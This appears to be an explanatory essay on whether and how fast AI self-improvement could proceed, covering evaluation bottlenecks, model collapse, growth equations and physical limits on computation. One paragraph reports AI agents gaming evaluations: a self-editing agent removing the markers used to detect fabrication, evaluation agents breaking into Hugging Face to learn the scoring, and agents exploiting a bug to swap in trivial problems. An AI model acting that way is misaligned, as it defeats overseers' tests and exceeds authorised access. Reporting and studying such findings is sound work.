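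In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. It tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of earlier versions it can return to. Over 80 rounds, its success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent on a set of real software repairs and from 14 to 31 percent on a second set of tasks. A variant that always built on its latest version gained much less, because one bad change made further progress harder. The language model inside the agent never changed, so these gains are weak evidence of what an AI could do by redesigning the model itself.

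Other gains have levelled off sooner. Genewein and colleagues write that today's models plateau fairly quickly when given more and more computation to think about a problem. The performance of the small model that Gai and colleagues trained on transcripts from its own scaffold also levelled off, below what the scaffold had reached.

Yampolskiy gives an older example of why self-improvement can stop early. A program that makes other programs faster can also work on its own code. It might gain 20 percent in speed the first time, 3 percent the second, and soon nothing. The new version runs faster but uses the same methods, so it finds the same improvements as before. To keep improving, a system must also get better at finding improvements.

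### Testing work that no human can judge

An AI that relies on tests to improve itself needs good ones. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. People can't reliably grade work that is better than their own, at least not fast enough, and nobody has a practical test of *general* intelligence above human level. It can even be hard to decide whether a change is an improvement. Yampolskiy asks, for example, how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker.

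Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that language models can now propose changes so easily that checking them has become the bottleneck. They warn against letting a single model propose the changes, set the goal and judge the results, since its scores might then rise only because its proposals and judgments have become more consistent with each other.

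Systems under strong pressure to score well also find flaws in their tests. In some runs, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on a test for fabrication by removing the markers that researchers used to detect fabrication. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

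Genewein and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. These agents could not punish the cheats, and the experimenters think that the power to do so could have contained the cheating.

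Some tests of an AI's ability work however good the system becomes. The proof checker Lean can check a proof that no human could have found, a clock can time a program, and two versions of a chess program can play each other. Self-improvement will probably go furthest in areas with tests like these. To test general intelligence, Genewein and colleagues suggest using open-ended goals such as scientific progress, though the results would be slow to arrive and hard to interpret. An AI might therefore become much better at mathematics and programming long before anyone, including the AI, could tell whether its advice on running a country had improved.

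### Running out of data

Developers train language models on human writing, and their demand for it is growing faster than the supply. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out this decade. AIs can produce any amount of new text, but training on it carelessly can make the next model worse.

This decline, called model collapse, happens partly because rare topics drop out of the training data. If 1 percent of a model's texts mention a rare disease and the next model trains on a random 100 of the model's texts, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, and each later model trains only on its predecessor's texts, no later model will learn about the disease.

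Zenil and colleagues stress that the outcome depends on how developers mix old and new data. In a simple model that ignores sampling errors, if a share α of each generation's data comes from the real world, each generation multiplies the gap between the AI's picture and reality by 1 − α. With 10 percent real data, 12 percent of the original gap remains after 20 generations. The gap still shrinks towards zero if the share of real data falls slowly enough, for example from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on. If the share halves each generation, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, about 29 percent of the gap remains permanently.

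Real data can stop a model from getting worse, but imitation alone does not push a model to do better than its data. Training on a selection of the model's best work can. A model that solves a certain type of mathematics problem one time in ten has a 99.5 percent chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. If a checker picks out the correct solutions, the next model can train on those alone. This resembles AlphaZero's loop, and it needs a good checker, so a shortage of data partly becomes the evaluation problem.

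AIs can also collect new data by acting in simulations or in the real world, or get more out of the data they have. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games recorded in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict, but with enough computation the models learned more structure from them. Given these options, Genewein and colleagues think the data shortage may slow progress without stopping it.

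### Perfecting the wrong design

An AI could also get stuck by perfecting a design with limited potential. Most learning systems work well because they have built-in assumptions about the patterns they will encounter. A predictor built on the assumption that every pattern repeats within ten steps learns short patterns quickly, but it can't learn longer ones even with unlimited computation. Genewein and colleagues expect such assumptions to limit the most general abilities of any system that relies on them too heavily.

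Zenil and colleagues argue that training a model only to predict the next piece of text has a limit of this kind, because it does not lead to the ideal predictor behind AIXI, which gives shorter programs more weight. They tested 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits from a set of 177,591 programs, and compared them with a simple method that counts how often each digit has appeared. A predictor that combined many methods and gave counting a tenth of the weight would always assign the true sequence at least a tenth of the probability that counting does. None met that standard. After 24 digits, the best model assigned about a twenty-third of that probability, and the median model was worse by a factor of roughly 100 billion. The tests gave no evidence that larger models came closer to the ideal.

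These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and printing digits is an unusual task for them. Zenil and colleagues also say that the newest systems from the leading companies can build and test explicit programs, which makes them better candidates, though still limited. This fits Genewein and colleagues' view that today's methods may keep improving as developers add new components, without having to be replaced.

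If a clean break turns out to be necessary, AIs may be better placed than people to make one. A researcher who spends ten years on an unpopular design risks their career. A company could assign each of a thousand copies of an AI to a different unpopular design and keep an archive of the results, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does on a small scale. But if the copies share assumptions, they may all overlook the same alternative.

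### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of Genewein's report, suspects that AIs trained mainly on human writing can't go beyond human concepts. People extracted concepts such as force from their experience of the world, and the models received them ready-made. He argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because that requires an agent with experiences to connect symbols with physical reality. On this view, a single AI could be faster than us and remember more, but it would never have a fundamentally new idea.

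The report illustrates this with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity without being given calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. In 2025, Hassabis proposed a similar test, in which an AI must discover general relativity from what Einstein knew, and said that AI could not yet do it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 doesn't settle the matter, because people had already supplied the concepts needed to state the problem.

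The computer scientist Neil Lawrence gives a different reason for doubt. People take in and pass on information very slowly compared with how much their brains process, so they have to compress the world into deep abstractions. A machine that can absorb everything at high speed may never need to form such abstractions.

AlphaZero is some evidence against the barrier. It developed its own judgements about openings, tactics and the value of each piece in different positions without human games to learn from or, as far as anyone knows, experience in Lerchner's sense. But the rules of chess already define the pieces and the goal, while a scientist has to decide what the basic units are. Philosophers also disagree about whether only an agent with experiences can discover concepts, and a machine that learned directly from sensors and experiments might not have the same limitation.

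Even if the barrier is real, Genewein and colleagues think large groups of AIs could become far more capable than people by using human concepts faster and more thoroughly. This seems right for much of engineering and medicine, but less convincing for problems that require a new idea, since a million copies that all lack the idea may do no better than one.

### Whether leaving every architecture means leaving every limit

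By redesigning itself, an AI can remove any limit specific to a particular design. A transformer that can't track five cups in a single pass can track them if it takes notes, and an AI held back by its training data can start doing experiments. But an AI could escape the limits of each architecture in turn and still be subject to limits that apply to all of them.

An AI that redesigns itself without taking in outside data is still running the program it started as, so it remains subject to Legg's result that every program has tasks it cannot learn. If the AI does take in data, the limit on what it can learn keeps rising, but only as fast as it receives data from the world.

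An AI on a fixed computer can also improve itself only a limited number of times, because the computer's memory can hold only finitely many programs. If every redesign scores strictly higher than the one before on some fixed measure, no program can appear twice, so the improvements must end. This argument doesn't establish how good the final program would be.

Yampolskiy speculates that if intelligence has an upper limit, self-improving AIs with different starting designs would converge on the same design, the shortest program that reaches the limit. That program would be something like a practical version of AIXI. He allows that the AIs might not converge if several equally short programs reach the limit, or if they specialise in different environments. An AI would also stop well short of any common endpoint if it got stuck because it couldn't test its successors or because its whole approach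 had a low ceiling.

An AI that had found the best program for its computer could still improve by getting a better computer. Hutter calls this an inward explosion when the AI uses a fixed amount of matter. He expects it to stop once that matter has become the best computer physics allows. After that, the AI could grow only by using more matter, until it had used everything within reach.

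## Whether self-improvement could continue without end

A self-improving AI might stall long before it had used all the matter within reach, because each improvement could be smaller or harder to find than the last. Or each improvement could make the next one easier, so that progress kept speeding up. Economists and AI researchers often compare these possibilities with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

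A is a measure of the AI's ability, t is time, and k sets the overall pace. The left side is the speed at which A grows, and the exponent r determines how that speed depends on A. Doubling A doubles the speed if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2. If r is 0, the speed is the same whatever A is. If r is negative, the AI improves more slowly as it becomes more capable, because the remaining improvements are so much harder.

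Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1:

| r | A at time t | A at t = 0.9 | A at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + 2t) | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 1 + t | 1.9 | 11 |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.1 | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.5 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 10 | none, because A reaches infinity at t = 1 |

With r = 2, the equation is dA/dt = A², so a small gain dA takes time dA/A². Adding up these times as A grows from 1 gives t = 1 − 1/A, so A = 1/(1 − t). A reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and it passes every finite number before t = 1. For any exponent r above 1, A goes to infinity at t = 1/(r − 1), which is t = 10 when r = 1.1. Ord calls growth singular if it would reach infinity at a finite date.

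When the exponent r is below 1, A grows more slowly than exponentially but still passes every finite level eventually. Even with r = −1 it reaches a million, though only at about t = 500 billion. The equation has no term for a ceiling, so in this model self-improvement continues without end for any r, and r determines only its speed.

### Why hardly anyone expects the infinity

Such a curve can fit well and then fail, as it did for world population. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted it would reach infinity by 2026 (Thorstad, 2024, *Against the singularity hypothesis*). It is now about 8 billion and growing more slowly.

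Researchers who use these models of AI expect them to fail in the same way. In finite systems, Genewein and colleagues note, friction usually slows such growth long before the predicted date and produces an S-shaped curve. The simplest S-curve comes from subtracting a small term from exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling on A. When A is a thousandth of K, the extra term slows growth by only 0.1 percent, too little to notice. When A is half of K, the term halves the growth rate, and when A reaches K, growth stops.

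A model that reaches infinity at a finite date can still be useful before it breaks down. Ord points out that it might fit for only a short time but describe a rise of many orders of magnitude in that time. The infinity is a sign that some factor missing from the model must take over before the predicted date.

### How long each round takes

In many recent models, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time, because the models use the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where this happens for every r above 1. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of equation. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers learn a little from one another. Then dA/dt = A log A. Starting from 2, A grows faster than any exponential and passes 10⁴⁴ by t = 5, but it is finite at every date.

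In this kind of model, only a narrow range of equations behaves that way. The range becomes much wider once the model includes the generation time, which is the time an AI takes to design, train and test a successor before that successor can start the next round.

If r = 2 again but growth happens in monthly rounds, each adding A² to A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after five months and ten trillion after six. If growth were continuous, A would reach infinity after one month. With monthly rounds it never does, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

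To reach infinity, the rounds themselves must get shorter. Compare an AI that doubles its ability every month with one that takes a month for its first doubling, half a month for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on:

| Doublings | Growth in ability | Time with monthly rounds | Time with halving rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 month | 1 month |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 months | 1.5 months |
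| 10 | 1,024 times | 10 months | 84 minutes short of 2 months |
| 20 | about a million times | 20 months | 5 seconds short of 2 months |

The AI that doubles every month grows by a factor of about 10³⁶ in ten years but never reaches infinity. The AI whose rounds each take half as long as the one before would fit infinitely many doublings into two months. To keep to that schedule, it would have to complete its 54th round in less than one clock cycle of a three-gigahertz chip.

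How much each round adds hardly matters to whether growth is singular. If the AI whose rounds halve in length added just 1 to its ability each time instead of doubling it, it would still reach infinity after two months. But if its rounds took 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it would complete only about 91,000 rounds in the first year. The total time for these rounds grows without bound, so growth would not be singular however much each round added. Ord proves that growth in rounds is singular only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and the gains add up to more than any finite amount.

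Generation time also has a large effect on growth that isn't singular. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction rate doubled only every two minutes because 0.6 percent of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had produced the same factor of 1.0006 on their own, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second.

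Solomonoff's speed explosion happens because faster computers shorten each round of improvement. Chalmers adds rising intelligence in a scenario where each AI builds a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. Each AI experiences this work as taking two years, but in calendar time the rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. If the successors were more intelligent but no faster, each round would still take two years and intelligence would grow only exponentially.

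### Steps that thinking cannot hurry

Rounds of self-improvement cannot keep getting shorter if they include physical work. Someone has to mine materials, build factories and supply power before a better chip design becomes a better computer. Suppose a round consists of nine months of design and three months of making chips. AIs that think a thousand times faster would finish the design in under seven hours, but making the chips would still take three months, so the whole round would be only about four times as fast.

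Some rounds of self-improvement are much shorter than others. Ord estimates that developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, while improving a model's initial training takes months and rewriting a scaffold takes seconds. But changes to the scaffold alone are unlikely to improve an AI very much.

Adding researchers doesn't necessarily make a round shorter either. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines trying to double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to find, make and test changes, probably several times over. Similarly, some of the calculations in training an AI need the results of earlier ones. With more chips, a company can do more training runs at once, but each run takes as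 long as before.

A company also cannot avoid these steps by trying every possible version of a model at once. A model with ten trillion parameters has 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions, even if each parameter is a single bit. Trammell calculates that just storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it even in many times the age of the universe.

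### From faster growth to a plateau

If rounds have a minimum length and each multiplies ability by about the same factor, Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases:

1. Humans do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AIs take over more and more of the work. Rounds get shorter, and growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, at a much faster pace.
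4. Ability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows until it stops.

Suppose each round of self-improvement doubles an AI's ability, the first round takes a year, and each later round takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If this pattern continued without limit, ability would reach infinity after ten years. But if no round can take less than a month, the rounds reach that minimum after about nine years and two months, when ability is about 17 million times its starting level. From then on, ability doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year. If there is also a ceiling at a billion times the starting level, growth will slow sharply within about six months of that point.

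For the first nine years, this AI would follow the singular curve exactly. Neither the minimum round nor the ceiling would show in its record, so anyone forecasting from past growth alone would expect it to reach infinity in the tenth year. A forecaster who knew how long chips take to make could make a better forecast. Ord suggests that regulators might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

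### Chalmers's proportionality argument

The example assumes that every round doubles ability. Chalmers has the best-known argument that gains would keep coming at a steady rate:

1. Humans build an AI that is more intelligent than they are, say by 10 percent.
2. An increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is the proportionality thesis.
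3. The new AI can therefore design a system at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best that humans could design. If the AI is itself the best they could design, its successor will be at least 10 percent more intelligent than it is.
4. The same reasoning applies to the successor. Unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it, the 49th AI in the series will be more than 100 times as intelligent as humans.

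If a hundred steps are enough to reach superintelligence, the thesis only has to hold for those hundred steps, and Chalmers accepts that physical limits would end the series at some point. He also gives a version that doesn't need a general measure of intelligence. For example, programming ability might improve itself, and scientific ability might rise with it. But if the two had little connection, the AIs might become superb programmers while remaining mediocre scientists.

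His evidence for the thesis is brief. He expects a 10 percent rise in intelligence to lead to breakthroughs that make the next rise larger than 10 percent. He says that even among people, a fairly small difference in design ability can determine whether someone designs a computer, as Alan Turing did, or designs nothing important.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the series would level off if the gains kept shrinking. Chalmers replied that he had specified a minimum gain for every step, so a critic has to show why some step would fall short of it. This answers the objection to the logic, but the argument still depends on the proportionality thesis, for which Chalmers has little evidence.

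### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the Turing example cannot support the thesis. It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the fiftieth round of self-improvement. Using it this way also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

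He also gives evidence that progress gets harder, and compares it to fishing in a pond, where the fish left after the easy catches near the surface are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed.

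*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of this pattern, found research effort rising and productivity per researcher falling in nearly all of the many industries, products and firms it covered. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, and chips kept improving at a steady rate only because the industry kept adding researchers. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would have the same difficulty, since it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

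Thorstad's other evidence is that huge increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in results. Chess and Go ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while the computing power behind them grew exponentially, and protein folding and weather prediction show the same pattern. But progress in chess is exponential when measured by the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to find a better measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon now grows that way, though it covers a narrow set of tasks.

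Yudkowsky uses evolution to argue against the idea that each improvement must require far more work than the last. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He concedes that this is a great simplification, and it is weak evidence about AI because natural selection doesn't search for improvements the way a researcher does. His other point seems better. People have never been able to use science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, so the history of science shows what happens when researchers can't use their discoveries to improve their own minds.

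### When more researchers outrun harder problems

Progress can speed up even if every improvement is harder to find than the last, provided that the number of researchers grows fast enough. Economists write this as:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research effort, and δ (delta) is how much each unit achieves. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) is higher if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster.

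Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, and let AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run, so L grows in proportion to A. The right side then contains A to the power of 1 + λ − β, which is r in the simple growth equation. It is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Researchers therefore try to estimate λ/β, the returns to research, which is roughly how many times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Growth explodes if the returns are above 1. (Some papers call this ratio r as well.)

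If chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings, so the returns were about five doublings of density per doubling of effort. Ideas were getting harder to find, but far too slowly to stop an explosion if each doubling in density had also doubled the number of researchers. This doesn't show that an explosion in chips is likely, because the industry also needed factories that cost billions of dollars each.

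The returns to effort on AI software, which needs no new factories, are less certain. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in Epoch AI's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, first measured effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of the returns were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, but the ranges were wide and extended below 1.

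They then used OpenAI data from late 2022 onward. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of training language models rose about threefold. If computing counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which puts the returns at about 0.96. Genewein and colleagues cite a newer estimate that efficiency has been rising sixfold a year, which would raise the returns to about 1.6. Whether the calculation predicts explosive growth therefore depends on which uncertain estimate of efficiency is used.

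Both figures also depend on the assumption that the computing power available for experiments grows along with the number of researchers. In an explosion driven by software alone, that computing power would hardly grow. Ho and Whitfill consider a standard formula in which extra researchers can partly make up for missing experiments. This formula cuts the returns to a third, which puts all of their estimates below 1. If extra researchers couldn't make up for them at all, no level of returns would produce an explosion.

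Others are more confident. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* how progress in one industry helps research in others and how a richer economy pays for more research. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere leads to singular growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

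These models mostly add workers rather than intelligence, so much depends on how useful a million copies would be. Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson wrote *Rebooting the singularity* in reply to sceptics such as Thorstad. In a discussion of the paper, Kirk-Giannini compares copying one excellent engineer with hiring more people. Each new hire would tend to be less talented than the last, while the copies would all be excellent. A reader answered that the copies would also share the engineer's blind spots.

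Trammell argues that the usual estimates leave out how fast AIs get better at dividing up work. If they improve at this as quickly as their numbers grow, the standard forecast of an explosion holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if they improve slowly enough, progress becomes a faster exponential without exploding. Returns below 1 would still rule out an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but returns above 1 would not be enough to predict one. Nobody has measured how fast AIs get better at dividing up work. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

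Better measurements might still not settle the matter. Ord warns that growth near the threshold is extremely sensitive to small differences. In the simple equation, an AI that starts at 1 reaches 2.6 at t = 1 if r is 0.9, and 2.9 if r is 1.1. Rough data could hardly distinguish the two. By t = 10, the first AI has reached 1,024 and the second has reached infinity. The returns to research may also change, so even an exact measurement today would not show what they will be after ten more rounds.

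### How fast growth is and where it stops

Most of Thorstad's objections are about speed. If they are right, an intelligence explosion is unlikely, but AI could still end up far beyond humans after a century or two of ordinary progress. Whether diminishing returns impose a ceiling depends on how quickly they diminish. In Chalmers's example, where each gain is half the previous one, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. If the gains were instead 10 percent, 10/2 percent, 10/3 percent and so on, intelligence would rise without limit, but doubling it would take about 620 generations and a tenfold rise would take about six billion. An AI improving at that rate would have no ceiling in theory, but in practice it would improve too slowly for anyone to see it get much better.

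Fast growth can also end early. An AI that doubles its ability every month until its design reaches a ceiling at 1,000 times the starting level would stop improving after about ten months. Another that starts at the same level and improves by 10 percent a year, with a ceiling a thousand times higher, would catch up after about 73 years and need as long again to reach its own ceiling. A company that compared them only over the first year would choose the first design, which is worse in the long run, though it might have good commercial reasons to do so.

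The speed of self-improvement may matter more for safety than either limit. Ord notes that making AI research ten times faster, even without changing the shape of the progress curve, would bring a decade of progress every year and leave society little time to react. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend a weak version of the singularity hypothesis, which they consider nearly as worrying as the strong version and much easier to support.

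## Physical limits on computation and the distance to them

The growth equation doesn't include a ceiling, but there are several physical limits on computation. A computer needs energy to run and room to store information. It gives off heat when it erases information, and its parts cannot exchange signals faster than light. Physicists have a formula for each limit, and the formulas hold for any design.

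### Energy and speed

To change a bit from 0 to 1, a computer has to move some physical system, such as an electron, into a state that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the old one. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that this takes a minimum time, which depends on the system's average energy E:

shortest time per operation = πħ / 2E

most operations per second = 2E / πħ

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, therefore allows at most 6 × 10³³ operations a second.

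Spreading the same energy over more logic gates (the parts that carry out single operations) does not increase the total number of operations a computer can perform per second, as the physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. With a thousand times as many gates, each gate runs a thousand times more slowly. An AI could redesign itself to achieve more with each operation, but that would not raise the limit on how many it can perform.

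Lloyd applied the formula to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, about the size of a laptop. By E = mc², it contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. For comparison, about 100 billion people have ever lived. If each of their brains had performed 10¹⁸ operations a second for 40 years, Lloyd's computer could perform the same total in less than a trillionth of a second.

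### Energy, size and memory

A system with N distinguishable states can store log₂ N bits, so a limit on states is also a limit on memory. Jacob Bekenstein found such a limit for a sphere of radius R that contains energy E:

most bits = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

Bekenstein's bound limits one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre to about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits of information. Only a black hole reaches this bound, and a black hole with a volume of one litre would have about seven times the mass of the Earth.

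Lloyd therefore made a lower estimate. He treated the litre as full of light with the same total energy as the kilogram of matter and counted the states the light could be in, which gave a memory of about 2 × 10³¹ bits. He ignored other kinds of particles, but including them would make little difference, since 10,000 times as many kinds would only multiply the memory by ten.

### Why Lloyd's computer is not a design

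Lloyd's figures are upper bounds, and he stresses that engineers may never reach them. To use all its energy for computing, the machine would have to turn all its matter into radiation at about 600 million degrees. Lloyd compares the contents of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. No known material could contain radiation that hot, and nobody knows how to control it precisely enough to compute with it.

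Correcting errors would also produce heat, because the computer has to erase the wrong bits. Even if Lloyd's machine made only about one error in ten billion operations, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, through the surface of a one-litre box. Lloyd concludes that such a machine would have to run below the maximum speed that the laws of physics allow.

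Small quantum computers already flip bits as fast as the speed formula allows for the energy of the interactions they use. They are slow by Lloyd's standard because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their atoms and takes no part in the computation.

Lloyd also estimates what a kilogram of ordinary, solid matter could do. It contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If most of them stored one bit each, and electrical forces changed each bit 10¹⁵ times a second, the machine would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second, about ten orders of magnitude below the upper bound and about 25 above a current AI chip. It would use up the 10⁴⁰ operations in Christiano's counting argument in one second. Getting data in and out would be difficult, though. Reading even 10²³ bits one after another, at a trillion bits a second, would take more than 3,000 years.

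### The heat from erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer found in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. The laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one, so a bit that disappears from memory has to leave its trace somewhere else. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Landauer's limit is the least heat that a computer must give off for each bit it erases:

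least heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Room temperature is about 293 kelvin, so the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 293 × 0.693, or 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One watt can therefore erase at most 3.6 × 10²⁰ bits a second. On Earth, chilling the chip does not reduce the total energy needed, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy moving heat into the warmer surroundings as the colder chip saves.

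The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A machine that captured all of it and worked at room temperature could erase about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. If each arithmetic operation erased ten bits, the machine could do 1.4 × 10⁴⁶ operations a second. Even if a human brain does 10¹⁸ operations a second, that would be enough to match about 10²⁸ brains.

The machine would also have to shed its heat. A surface at room temperature radiates about 420 watts per square metre, so the machine would need as much surface area as a sphere with a radius of 270 million kilometres, nearly twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

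### Computing without erasing

Before Landauer, John von Neumann had guessed that every logical operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. Landauer showed that this limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate loses none, because its input can be worked out from its output. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so the inputs can't be worked out from a 0.

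A logic gate that keeps its inputs alongside its answer is reversible, because it loses no information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any computation with such gates. The leftover inputs soon fill the memory, but the computer can copy the answer and then run the computation backwards, which clears the memory without erasing any information. In principle, it can draw the energy for each operation from a battery and return it afterwards.

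Landauer's limit is therefore less strict than the limit on speed, because a different design can avoid most of the energy loss. If a machine erased only one bit per million operations, the Sun's output would support about 1.4 × 10⁵³ operations a second. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones. But running the computation backwards takes extra time and memory, and correcting errors still requires erasure, so a real machine would always give off some heat.

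### Size and delay

More matter and energy allow more operations and more memory, but they also take up more space. Light covers 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, and nothing can carry a signal faster:

| Distance | Length | Time for light to cross | Cycles of a 3-gigahertz chip in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a large chip | 3 centimetres | 0.1 billionths of a second | 0.3 |
| Straight through the Earth | 12,700 kilometres | 0.04 seconds | 130 million |
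| Across the Earth's orbit | 300 million kilometres | 17 minutes | 3 trillion |
| Across the Milky Way | 100,000 light years | 100,000 years | 10²² |

Light in a glass fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a message sent through fibre to the other side of the world takes at least a tenth of a second.

Whether a signal delay matters depends on how fast the mind thinks. The fastest nerve fibres carry a signal across 15 centimetres of brain in about 1.5 milliseconds, and light travels 450 kilometres in that time. A machine 450 kilometres wide that thought at human speed could therefore be as closely connected as a human brain. If it thought a million times faster, it could be no more than 45 centimetres wide to stay as closely connected.

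A larger machine must either wait for signals from all its parts before each step, which makes it slow, or let each part continue with whatever information has arrived, which makes it less unified. Suppose a machine fills the Earth's orbit and each part thinks a million times faster than a person. A message takes 17 minutes to cross the machine, and in that time each part does about 32 years' worth of human thinking. A question and its answer would take the equivalent of more than 60 years. The parts could form quite different beliefs in that time, so the machine would be more like a society than a single mind.

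The need to shed heat makes it harder to increase a machine's computing power without also increasing its delays. If a machine loses heat through its surface, doubling its width gives it four times the surface area, so it can do four times as much work per second. Signals also take twice as long to cross it. Doing a hundred times as much work therefore means ten times the delay, unless each operation produces less heat.

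Even in Lloyd's one-litre computer, communication is slow relative to computation. A signal takes a third of a billionth of a second to cross the machine, and each bit can change about ten billion times in that time. Compressing the machine would reduce the delay. At the limit, it would become a black hole far smaller than a proton, and its parts could communicate about as fast as they computed. But its memory would shrink to 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, and it would evaporate within about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Nobody knows whether a black hole can compute anything useful.

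Communication delay matters little when the work divides easily among distant parts, as in a search through a trillion candidate drugs. A long chain of steps that each depend on the one before would run faster on a small, dense machine than on one the size of a planet.

### The observable universe

The same formulas give rough bounds for the observable universe, which contains about 1.5 × 10⁵³ kilograms of ordinary matter. If all of it computed at the maximum speed, it would perform about 8 × 10¹⁰³ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹²¹ operations over the 13.8 billion years since the big bang. Including dark matter and dark energy would multiply the total by about 20.

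Bekenstein's formula puts the universe's maximum memory at about 10¹²³ bits. This is only a rough guide, because physicists derived the formula for isolated objects with weak gravity, not for an expanding universe. The light left over from the big bang could store about 10⁹⁰ bits.

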